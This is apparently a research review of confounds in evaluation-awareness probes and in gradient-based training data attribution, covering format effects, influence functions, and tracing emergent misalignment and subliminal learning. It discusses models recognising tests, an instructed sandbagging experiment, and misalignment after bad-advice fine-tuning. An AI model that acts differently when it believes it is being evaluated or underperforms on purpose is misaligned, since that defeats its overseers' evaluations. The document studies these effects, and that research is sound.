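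The same approach could help with evaluation-awareness probes. Researchers could have DeepSeek rewrite a user message as a benchmark question, then rewrite that question as an ordinary message, and compare the probe's scores on the two. Both versions would have DeepSeek's style, so its effect should largely cancel out in the comparison. Researchers could also rewrite real benchmark questions in both directions. If the paired probe began to classify DeepSeek's versions of real test questions as user messages, it would be relying on signs of rewriting.

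However, RATE would not have removed the leaked answers. DeepSeek added them when it converted messages into benchmark questions, and converting the questions back would not have required filling in an "Answer:" field. This difference violates the first assumption, so researchers would still need to inspect the rewrites.

### Scores that depend on the training prompts

Researchers also choose how to word the prompts that define the probe's direction, and Noël tested the effect of that choice. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. The task was identical in every pair. For each pair, he built a probe direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models, scored it on the Situational Awareness Dataset, and calculated how the score correlated with model size.

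The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. Changing only the wording for ordinary use could move it from +0.94 to −0.82. Extreme correlations are easy to get with only four models. But each pair gave a similar trend when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test prompts, so the variation did not come mainly from the choice of prompts.

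Published studies disagree about the effect of model size. Chaudhary and colleagues found that scores rise in larger models, while *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports the opposite. Noël attributes the disagreement to the choice of prompts, because both published correlations fall within the range he found. But that range is wide enough to include almost any correlation, and the two studies also used different models. His experiment shows only that wording could have caused the disagreement.

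Using more test prompts would not fix the problem. Noël calculated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if differences in scores reflect only stable differences between models and 0 if they reflect none. With one pair of wordings, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from only four models, and results for two other model families differed in size but were in the same direction.

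Noël built control directions from Manek's training pairs by randomly swapping which answer counted as the aware one, so the directions carry no information about evaluation. He then chose the best layer in the usual way. These directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, because the researcher picks the best of dozens of layers and gives credit for ranking prompts in either order.

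Larger models often have more layers to choose from, which alone could raise their scores. When Noël corrected for this in Chaudhary and colleagues' results, the correlation between score and size fell only slightly, from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël has not repeated the test with meaningless directions, because that would require running all 15 models.

Chaudhary and colleagues had also left Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because the scores did not rise with size, and suggested that the models might have seen the test data during training. In Noël's experiment, smaller Qwen models outscored larger ones with half of the 36 pairs. If memorization of the test data explained this advantage, it should not depend so much on the wording.

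### Whether larger models rely less on format

Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to judge whether each prompt came from a test or from real use and to explain their judgments. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted the explanations by their main reason. The table lists the models from smallest to largest and leaves out explanations that fit none of the four categories.

| Model | Layout or formatting | Artificial-looking content | Recognizing a benchmark | Reasoning about the prompt's purpose |
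|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5% | 52.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 38.5% | 51.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.5% | 39.0% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 28.0% | 32.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Singh and Chaudhary group the first two categories as surface features. Their combined share falls from 90% or more in the three smallest models to between 60% and 66% in the two largest. Most of this drop comes from fewer references to artificial-looking content, such as made-up names. References to formatting fall much less, and Gemma 3 12B cites formatting almost as often as Gemma 3 4B. A model can also recognize a benchmark by remembering a dataset, without understanding the situation.

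The models' stated reasons may differ from what determined their answers. The models were told to give "specific structural or semantic evidence", which encourages comments about format. Larger models may also simply write more sophisticated explanations for the same judgment.

In a second test, which did not rely on explanations, Singh and Chaudhary used integrated gradients to score the tokens in 300 prompts for two of the models. The highest-scoring 5% of tokens received about 70% of the credit in Phi-3 Mini, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. This fits the idea that the smaller model relies on a few conspicuous markers, but the comparison covers only two models, and the researchers had built the prompts around formatting and artificial content.

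### Evidence for a signal beyond format

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Devbunova's prompts on a wider range of models. They first asked the models which prompts came from tests. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622, and some models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to about 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 0.644 to 0.491. So the models' answers, like the standard probe, seem to depend heavily on format.

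Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have an internal representation of evaluation that persists when the format changes. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on altered versions of other prompts from that dataset. The model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.983 or higher.

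These alterations did little to change the relevant formatting. One added instructions to answer in a particular data format, and the other two added an introduction saying that the AI was undergoing testing. Each added the same text to every prompt and left the original question in place, including words like "choices" that identify the test questions. A probe that detected only those words could therefore have worked just as well on the altered prompts.

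Nayan and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, using probes trained on yes-or-no questions about evaluation, as in Nguyen and colleagues' method. They tested these probes on Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models, and the best layers had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75. The training data did not contrast benchmarks with chats, so this is better evidence of a signal beyond format. But they chose each best layer using the test results, and the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. Noël's meaningless directions would be a useful comparison too.

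Changing a model's activations can show whether it uses the direction a probe has found. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Shifting its activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a statement that the model was in real use rather than a test recovered 83%. The model evidently responded to information about its situation, but not through anything that shifting the activations this way could control.

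Nayan and colleagues had more success by shifting three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once. This raised or lowered the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random shifts had no comparable effect. The direction therefore influences behavior, but it may not represent evaluation awareness. Shifting the model toward "evaluation" made it comply more often, whereas in a separate experiment on 35 models, telling them that a grader would assess their responses lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average.

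A tendency to agree could explain this difference. If the direction came from questions where "Yes" always meant awareness, moving along it might make the model more willing to say yes to any request, including a harmful one. One could test this explanation by repeating the experiment with a direction trained on some questions where "Yes" shows awareness and some where "No" does.

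## Tracing one output to training data: format, shared words and the property of interest

Format can also mislead researchers who trace a model's output to its training data. A training example can match the query, such as a question with its answer, in format, length or wording, or in the fact or skill the researchers want to trace.

### From removing an example to comparing gradients

Most influence scores estimate how much the model's loss on the query would rise without a given training example. The loss is low when the model gives the query's text a high probability, so a large rise means the example made that text more probable. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, are a common way to estimate this rise.

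The derivation starts by giving example z an extra weight ε in the average training loss. With n examples, ε = −1/n removes z completely. At the end of training, the gradient of the total loss should be zero. Requiring it to stay zero as ε changes gives

H · dθ/dε = −∇L(z)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving this equation shows how the parameters shift, and multiplying the shift by the gradient for query q shows how the loss on q changes. Setting ε to −1/n and dropping the constant factor leaves the influence function:

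I(z, q) = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Gradient similarity is a simpler score that leaves out the Hessian:

S(z, q) = ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

One training step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on q by about η times the gradient similarity, ∇L(z)·∇L(q). TracIn, a method from 2020, sums this dot product over several training checkpoints. Many later methods also divide by the lengths of the two gradients, which turns the score into a cosine.

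The Hessian can change which training example ranks first. In this invented case, the model has two parameters, the query's gradient is (2, 1), and the loss curves four times as sharply in the first direction as in the second.

| Training example | Gradient | Gradient similarity | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6/4 + 0 = 1.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2/4 + 2 = 2.5 |

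The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, since it has a row and a column for every parameter. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) approximates it from compressed training gradients. In this approximation, a direction counts as sharply curved if many training examples have large gradients along it. Dividing by the curvature therefore gives less weight to whatever those examples have in common.

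The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, which is rarely true of language models. To test how well the scores work despite this, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on 1,024 passages, then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. For a given query, the measured effects of the 50 removals had an average correlation of 0.40 with the LoRIF scores and 0.36 with those of an older method, LoGRA. The scores do reflect a passage's effect, but they rank individual passages only roughly.

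### What a query's gradient contains

Suppose the query is "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and the loss covers only the last word. The gradient combines every change to the model that would make "Warsaw" more probable. The model could link Poland to Warsaw, expect a city after "The capital of", or use the word "Warsaw" more often. A training example that pushes the model in any of these directions gets a positive score. If the query were a multiple-choice question with the answer "B", an example that taught the model to answer with a letter would also get a positive score.

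An example's length matters because its gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 365 million web passages for the sources of 5,415 facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the first passage that stated the fact. Without a correction for length, long irrelevant passages often ranked highest, and the average score was 0.003. Scaling every gradient to the same magnitude raised the average score to 0.252.

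The top results also tended to resemble the question template in wording. Chang and colleagues reduced this effect by estimating part of the Hessian from the queries, which gave less weight to directions the queries had in common. In a search over Wikipedia sentences, this raised the average score from 0.295 to 0.365. The correction suits a collection of unrelated facts, which share little besides the template. If every query had been about Poland, it would presumably have given less weight to directions related to Poland as well.

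### Shared words in the early results

Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic's summary of that work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), describes a query in which a model said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but were otherwise irrelevant. For a math problem, that model's most influential text shared the word "clip". The largest model's most influential texts were closer in meaning, and involved themes such as survival instinct for the shutdown query and the reasoning behind a similar problem for the math problem.

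If influence scores mostly reflected shared words, a search engine could replace them. BM25, a standard search formula, counts how often a query's words appear in each document and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model. Chang and colleagues compared it with TrackStar, their version of the influence function, on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They also took one extra training step on each of the top ten sentences and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

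| Sentences | Average score for finding the fact | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25's top ten | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| TrackStar's top ten | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Sentences labeled as stating the fact | Not applicable | 0.52% |

BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's sentences changed the model about twice as much. Even the sentences labeled as stating the fact had less effect than TrackStar's, possibly because a model that has already learned a fact gains little from reading it again. The extra training step measures how much a sentence would change the finished model, and the sentences that would change it most may not be the ones it learned the fact from.

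### Looking relevant and being influential

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. They had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the relevance of the top training example for each of 1,000 queries from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). They also measured the effect of one extra training step. RepSim, the first method in the table, ranks training examples by how similar the model's activations on them are to its activations on the query.

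| Method | What it compares | Relevance | Rise in the response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | Activations | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGRA | Gradients, corrected for curvature | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | Gradients, corrected for curvature | 3.04 | 0.986% |

RepSim's examples looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect. A researcher who judged the methods by reading the examples would have ranked these two in the wrong order. LoRIF scored highest on both measures, so relevance and influence do not have to conflict.

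The extra-step test might favor gradient methods, because gradient similarity estimates the effect of one training step, but this can't be the whole explanation. In Chang and colleagues' search of web passages, raw gradient similarity found examples that raised the answer's probability by only 0.04%, compared with 0.83% for BM25. Li and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small on many subsets of its data and checked how well each method's scores predicted the differences between the resulting models. The correlation was 0.34 for LoRIF and 0.01 for RepSim.

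In one case from Li and colleagues, LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked the same training example first for many different queries, including a request to write about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal question about negligence. In the example, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue presented as fiction, and the assistant adds a disclaimer but complies. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned a habit of adding a disclaimer and complying. But the example also contains a long passage of reasoning about safety, and its high rank may instead reflect that form, which responses to sensitive questions may share whether or not they comply. Comparing it with examples that have the same kind of reasoning but end in a refusal would help distinguish these explanations.

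### Crossing task and answer format

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated format from content with a crossed design. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school arithmetic, science and the output of computer code. They then wrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

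| Format class | Formats | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary judgment | True/False, Yes/No | True |
| Choice of four options | A–D, a–d, 1–4, W–Z | B |
| Structured text | JSON, a data format | {"answer": "Paris"} |

This produced 35 datasets. Kim and colleagues computed gradients for 64 questions from each, using only the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from vectors, so that shared answer words could not make the gradients similar. For each pair of datasets, they then averaged the cosine similarity between the gradient of every question in one and the gradient of every question in the other.

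Gradients for single questions are noisy, which pulls these averages toward zero. Kim and colleagues treat each gradient as a signal common to the dataset plus random noise. The average cosine between different questions in dataset A, which they call its coherence c_A, shows how strong the signal is. The correction is

corrected cosine = raw cosine / √(c_A · c_B)

If two datasets have a raw cosine of 0.02 and each has a coherence of 0.05, their corrected cosine is 0.02/√(0.05 × 0.05) = 0.4. With this much noise, even two datasets with identical signals would have a raw cosine of only 0.05, so 0.02 is not negligible.

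| Datasets compared | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Different tasks, same format class | About 0.4 |
| Same task, different format classes | About 0 |

The second row contains the same questions about the same material, yet their gradients were no more alike than those of unrelated datasets. The pattern held in models from four families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and at every training stage Kim and colleagues examined.

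The gradients still contained something besides format. The corrected cosine is 1 by definition when a dataset is compared with itself, but it was only about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format class. The difference could come from the task or from other features of the benchmarks, such as question wording.

The choice of formats probably also made the result stronger. In six of the seven formats, the answer is a single label or a word such as "True", so the loss covers almost none of the content. Answers written as ordinary sentences might have more in common with other answers on the same subject, but Kim and colleagues did not test any. They also measured plain gradient similarity, without a Hessian. A correction that discounts common directions might reduce the effect of format, as it reduced the effect of the question template in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

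### Format in the data that LESS selects

Researchers also use gradient similarity to choose training data. LESS, a method from 2024, ranks a pool of examples by how closely their gradients match those of a target benchmark and keeps the top 5%. Its developers wrote that it goes beyond surface form to select examples of the reasoning the benchmark requires. Kim and colleagues checked the answer formats of the examples LESS had chosen from a pool of about 270,000 that contained no data from the target benchmarks.

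| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share among selected examples, relative to the pool | Portion of such examples that LESS selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A letter | 3.7 times | 18.5% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | Step-by-step reasoning | 2.4 times | 12% |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | A short answer | 1.9 times | 9.5% |

The last column is the previous column multiplied by 5%, the share of the pool that LESS selected (for example, 3.7 × 5% = 18.5%). Format affected the ranking but did not determine it. For every target, LESS selected a disproportionate number of examples in the target's own format. But examples with a letter as the answer made up only 0.9% of the pool, so the selection could have included all of them, and LESS left out more than four-fifths.

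This part of the study has no crossed design. The examples with letter answers may also resemble MMLU in content, since many multiple-choice questions come from exams. The BBH figure also depends on how the researchers identify step-by-step reasoning, and falls from 2.4 to 1.7 if they count every example from a source devoted to it.

Kim and colleagues point out that examples in the right format often improve benchmark scores. A model that answers MMLU questions with a paragraph may lose points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. But they object to the claim that LESS finds examples of the required skill, and to the assumption that its gains would continue if format and skill were no longer correlated.

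A researcher can also want to explain the form of a response. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and found little agreement between those based on gradients, activations, text embeddings and shared words. They then read the nearest neighbors of selected examples. The neighbors BM25 found often shared only a stock instruction with the example, or a standard opening that gives the user an invented persona. Gradient methods tended to group examples with similar structure or behavior. Some groups mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's training data cutoff, although the topics were unrelated. This grouping would distract someone tracing a fact, but it might be useful to someone studying how a model tells users that it can't help.

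### Removing a grammatical rule and tracing it

Whether an influence score identifies the right training examples is hard to check without knowing which examples taught the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training one model on a full corpus and a second on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern. It then took test sentences that only the first model handled correctly and checked whether that model's influence scores led back to the removed sentences.

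Removing data can create a new confound. One set of test items pairs "Many skateboards also roll" with the ungrammatical "Many skateboards ever roll". A model that has never seen the word "ever" will favor the first sentence even if it hasn't learned any rule about where "ever" can appear. On the benchmark section that includes these items, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 51.5% after the removal. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested this pattern with sentences from a different dataset.

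The table gives results for their largest model, which they trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that contain the pattern. K-FAC approximates the Hessian in more detail than TrackStar does.

| Correct sentence | Incorrect twin | Accuracy with the data | Accuracy without it | Precision, gradient similarity | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
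|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the most precise method for all four patterns, with precision ranging from 30% to 86%. The figures for questions such as "Which girls ran?" are the least certain. The full model got only 58.7% of these pairs right, and guessing would get 50%, so it had barely learned the pattern. The filter that identified the relevant training sentences was also unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, it found 62% of the true cases, and 62% of the sentences it flagged were correct.

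BM25 had a precision of 100% on reflexives, the pattern in the last row, but this is little evidence of what the model learned from. The two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", and the researchers had identified the relevant training sentences by searching for reflexive pronouns, so a method that looks for the word "himself" is bound to succeed.

### Subtracting the incorrect twin

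The precision figures depend on a subtraction similar to the use of foils in saliency. Instead of ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence s⁺, Sindlinger and colleagues rank them by the influence contrast:

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

where s⁻ is the incorrect twin. A training sentence about boys or injuries should help the model predict both versions of "The boy hurt himself" about equally, so its contrast should be close to zero. The numbers below are invented.

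| Training sentence | Influence on "The boy hurt himself" | Influence on "The boy hurt herself" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt his knee. | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| The boy fell and hurt a friend. | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| The king crowned himself. | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The sentence about the king ranks last by ordinary influence but first by the contrast. The sentence about the knee keeps a little credit because "his" connects "boy" with masculine pronouns.

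In the real experiment, for reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by the correct sentence alone found far fewer of the relevant training sentences than ranking by the contrast. For the other two patterns and for facts, it worked almost as well. Perhaps a sentence like "There are few cars" already closely resembles the relevant training sentences, while most of "The boy hurt himself" has nothing to do with the rule for pronouns.

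The subtraction does not remove everything the twins share. Sindlinger and colleagues scale each sentence's gradient to the same length before comparing it with the training data, so if the two original gradients differ in length, their shared parts cancel only partly.

The contrast also isolates a difference in words, which may be narrower than a grammatical rule. Among the retrieved sentences that contained a reflexive, 96% used the same pronoun as the query. For words like "anymore", the figure was 79%. The choice of twin partly explains this overlap, because subtracting "herself" from "himself" favors sentences with "himself". A model could learn from these sentences which pronoun goes with "boy" without learning a rule that covers "themselves" and "ourselves".

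### Tracing facts

Sindlinger and colleagues applied the same procedure to facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They trained a model on Wikipedia and considered 3,221 facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model chose the right answer for three different phrasings. For the second model, they removed the sentences that mention both entities of a learned fact. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that entity was very common.

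Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model lost 261 of the facts the first could recall but gained 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing some facts also removed competing answers. For example, a model trained on few facts about Warsaw is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. If removing facts can improve other answers in this way, some of the 261 losses may also have causes other than the missing facts.

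Of the ten training sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each lost fact, only 19% mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. Sentences with a single entity are far more common in the corpus, so 19% could still be well above the share of all corpus sentences that mention both. Some of the top sentences contained the relation but neither entity, such as a sentence that used "capital of" about somewhere else.

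About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length. The name of a city contributes much of the gradient in a fragment of three or four words, but only a small part in a long sentence. The scaling kept long passages from dominating Chang and colleagues' results, but it can also push very short ones to the top.

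### Errors or real causes

A sentence that mentions only France doesn't state that Paris is there, but it might still make "France" a more likely word in general, which would help the model whenever France is the right answer. The influence contrast can't remove this effect, because subtracting the influence on "Paris is in Germany" from the influence on "Paris is in France" leaves anything that favors the word "France" over "Germany".

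Researchers could remove it with a crossed set of queries, by calculating the same contrast for a German city, such as Munich, and subtracting that as well. These invented numbers show the effect of two training sentences.

| Training sentence | Contrast of France with Germany, for Paris | The same contrast, for Munich | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France exports a lot of wine. | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
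| Paris is the largest city in France. | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The first sentence makes "France" more likely whichever city the query mentions, so its credit cancels. The second keeps most of its credit because it connects France with Paris in particular. The first sentence's score was correct, since the sentence does make the answer "France" more likely, but the sentence doesn't explain how the model knows where Paris is.

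There is good evidence that indirect examples can have effects. Of the 659 facts that the Wikipedia model had learned, 398 remained after the filter removed every sentence it could find that mentioned both entities. The filter probably missed some sentences that used unusual names, but the model must have learned many of these facts from something less direct. Earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite also found that removing such sentences only partly suppresses a fact.

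*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly for grammar. It ranks training sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns from BLiMP. Sentences containing a given pattern were more common among the top 60,000 than in the whole corpus, but most of the top 60,000 did not contain it. Removing the most influential of the sentences that lacked the pattern and retraining the model reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

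Shared words do not seem to explain this. For 14 of the 15 patterns, the indirect sentences shared fewer words with the test sentences than the direct ones did, and BM25 similarity did not account for their influence. Random sentences are a weak control, though, because they may differ from influential ones in length, topic and complexity. Removing random sentences matched on these features would better test whether the grammar of the indirect sentences is what helps.

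Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with a contrasting result. Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into the training data, either in a sentence that showed the rule directly, such as one in which the new word "loves herself", or in a more complex sentence that showed it indirectly. The models learned from the direct examples but did not generalize from the indirect ones. The two results are compatible if indirect evidence helps only when there is a lot of it or when the words are already familiar.

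Some high-ranking examples look like errors. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top result in Chang and colleagues' search was a listing for a podcast about comics and games. Others look absurd but could plausibly have affected the model's answer. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is in English, one of the top results was a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. That page could well make "English" a more likely answer to any question about a language.

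Reading an example is therefore a poor way to decide whether it mattered. Removing it and retraining the model is more reliable, but a single example usually has little effect, so researchers need to remove groups. To test whether sentences that mention only France help a model learn where Paris is, they could remove the sentences ranked most influential from one copy of the corpus, remove an equal number of other sentences about France from a second copy, and train a model on each. If both models lost the fact equally often, the ranking would have been no more useful than a search for the word "France".

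The influence contrast is hard to apply to behaviors such as refusal, which have no incorrect counterpart to compare against. For these behaviors, researchers have tried combining many queries or tracing a concept inside the model.

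## Tracing a behavior, not one output, to training data

When a chatbot flatters a user who asked for comments on a poem, tracing the reply to training data may lead to examples about poetry rather than examples that taught the model to flatter. The usual remedy is to collect flattering replies on many subjects and combine their gradients.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each query's gradient is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The behavior part has length 1 and is the same for every query. The topic part has length 3 and points in an unrelated direction for each query. The cosine between one query's gradient and the behavior part is then 1/√(1² + 3²), or 0.32, so a training example would score highly mainly by matching the topic.

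Averaging m queries leaves the behavior part at length 1, but the unrelated topic parts partly cancel, so their average has length 3/√m. With 25 queries, that length is 0.6, and the cosine rises to 1/√(1 + 0.36), or about 0.86.

Now suppose that every query also has the same format, which adds a third part of length f in a direction of its own. Averaging doesn't shrink this part, because it never varies:

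cosine = 1/√(1 + f² + 9/m)

| Queries averaged | Cosine with no shared format | Cosine with a shared format part of length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

In the last column, a training example that taught only the format would score twice as high as an equally strong example that taught only the behavior. The lengths are invented, but a large format part is realistic because format dominated the gradients that Kim and colleagues compared.

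Topics that are only similar, not identical, can also set a limit. If the topic parts of every pair of queries had a cosine of 0.1, the average of those parts would have a length of at least 0.95, and the cosine with the behavior could not exceed 0.73.

Splitting the queries into two halves and checking whether they give the same ranking does not rule out a shared confound, such as a common format, because the confound makes the halves agree more. For two separate sets of 22 queries, the cosine between the average gradients would be 0.71 without the shared format and 0.92 with it.

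### Subtracting what all the answers share

Researchers can remove a part that never varies only by subtracting it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by comparing several answers to the same question. They studied emergent misalignment in OLMo 3 7B, which they trained on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. They then asked the model 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, ten times each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned).

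To build the query gradient, they weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. If four answers scored 1, 2, 8 and 9, their weights would be −4, −3, +3 and +4. The weights add to zero, so anything that contributes equally to all four gradients, such as writing in English or discussing the question's topic, cancels out. A feature that separates good answers from bad ones on the same question, such as length, would remain.

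Paulo and colleagues tested the scores by removing 20% of the career advice and retraining, with 12 runs per condition. They compared the scores with those of WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
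| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All the training examples were bad advice in a similar format, so the ranking could not have worked just by separating bad advice from good. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because ranking the examples by length predicted little about the effect of removing them. But the scores may partly measure how well an example teaches bad career advice, rather than how far the damage spreads. Models trained on only the least influential 20% also gave bad career advice less often, at slightly below 80% compared with about 95%.

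Training on each tenth of the ranking gave a similar pattern of misalignment whether the query used 22, 36 or all 44 questions. By the arithmetic above, agreement between such similar sets is weak evidence that no confound is left. A test across categories is more informative. The questions covered everyday problems, safety, and the model's own opinions, and a ranking based on one category predicted misalignment in the other two only slightly less well than in its own.

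The choice of model mattered more. Scores from repeated runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the other two datasets. So an example that does a lot of damage in one model may do little in another.

The choice of queries mattered more in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026). In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Here, models came to prefer an animal after training on number sequences written by a model with that preference. For scores on individual tokens, queries whose reply was only the animal's name gave a stronger signal than queries with longer replies that mentioned it. This may be because the longer replies contain more incidental text.

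Weckbecker and colleagues also took the gradient similarity for the preferred animal and subtracted the average for 16 other animals. This should cancel the similarity that comes from a reply simply being an answer about animals. The subtraction helped little, perhaps because the remaining signal was too weak to rank the data. With or without it, gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

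Plain averaging can work if the training examples being compared have the same form. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by their average gradient similarity to a pool of harmful replies. The replies came from models that training on the insecure code had made misaligned, and no reply answered a coding question. Insecure examples tended to score higher, with an AUROC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. Because the two sets of code had the same form, the replies' shared chat format could not easily raise one set's scores more than the other's.

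Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to Tulu 3, a general training set of 939,343 examples whose safe and unsafe examples are not matched in form. Removing the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe replies lowered the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22%. The removed examples included many failed attempts to use tools, arithmetic problems told as stories, and direct coding tasks. These may weaken safety, or they may only share a form with the unsafe replies. Removing each type separately would help show which.

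### Tracing a concept instead of a reply

Another approach is to stop using the reply's loss, which covers every word in it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, choose a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". They measure how strongly a query activates it, f_v(q) = v · a(q), where a(q) is the model's activation on the query. The influence of training example z is then

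−∇f_v(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the influence function with the gradient of the activation in place of the gradient of the loss. The minus sign makes the score positive when training on z would raise the activation.

In one example, a misaligned model encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by the internal features it activated. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants highest. Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and these are closer to the model's misalignment. Both rankings came from a single reply, so averaging over several replies might have improved the one from ordinary influence functions.

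Kowal and colleagues also derive two scores that take less compute. They substitute the identity matrix for both the Hessian and the matrix that links changes on the training example to changes on the query. This removes the query from the formula. The resulting scores measure how far the training reply's activation lies along v, with or without subtracting the activation for the reply the model would have written itself.

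| Method | Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z) | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | −∇f_v(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | v · [a(z) − a(z′)] | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | v · a(z) | 57 seconds |

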